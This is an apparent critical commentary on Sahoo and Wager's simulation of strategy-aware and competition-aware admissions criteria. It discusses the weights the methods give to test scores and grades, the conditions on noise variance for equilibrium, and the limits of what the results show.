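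The weights help to explain the largest gap. In the trial for which Sahoo and Wager print them, the strategy-aware method gives every test and every grade a positive weight, whichever goal the college has. We would expect this from a method that ignores the limit on places, because it counts each extra applicant above the old threshold as a gain, and rewarding every test and grade lifts the most applicants above it. When the goal is to find students of low socioeconomic status, the competition-aware method gives all five grades negative weights, between −0.30 and −0.55. Sahoo and Wager also report that the model and equilibrium gradients often have opposite signs and are both much larger than their sum.

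Negative weights on grades would reward students for doing badly at school. In the simulation, lowering a grade takes a student as much effort as raising it by the same amount, which is hard to believe, since a student can lower a grade by not working. A college that wanted to use the method would have to restrict the weights or model this effort differently.

The noise in the simulation has a variance of 1.44. Given the assumed cost of changing test scores, this exceeds the 1.21 that guarantees a unique equilibrium but falls short of the 2.42 that guarantees the threshold settles, which the consistency theorem requires. The method still worked, perhaps because grades are costly to change, so applicants respond less to a criterion that relies on them.

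The results are good evidence that the estimator can improve a criterion when applicants behave as the model assumes, but not that real applicants behave this way. The trials began from random starting points, and for two of the three goals their final values differed very little, which gives some reassurance about local peaks.
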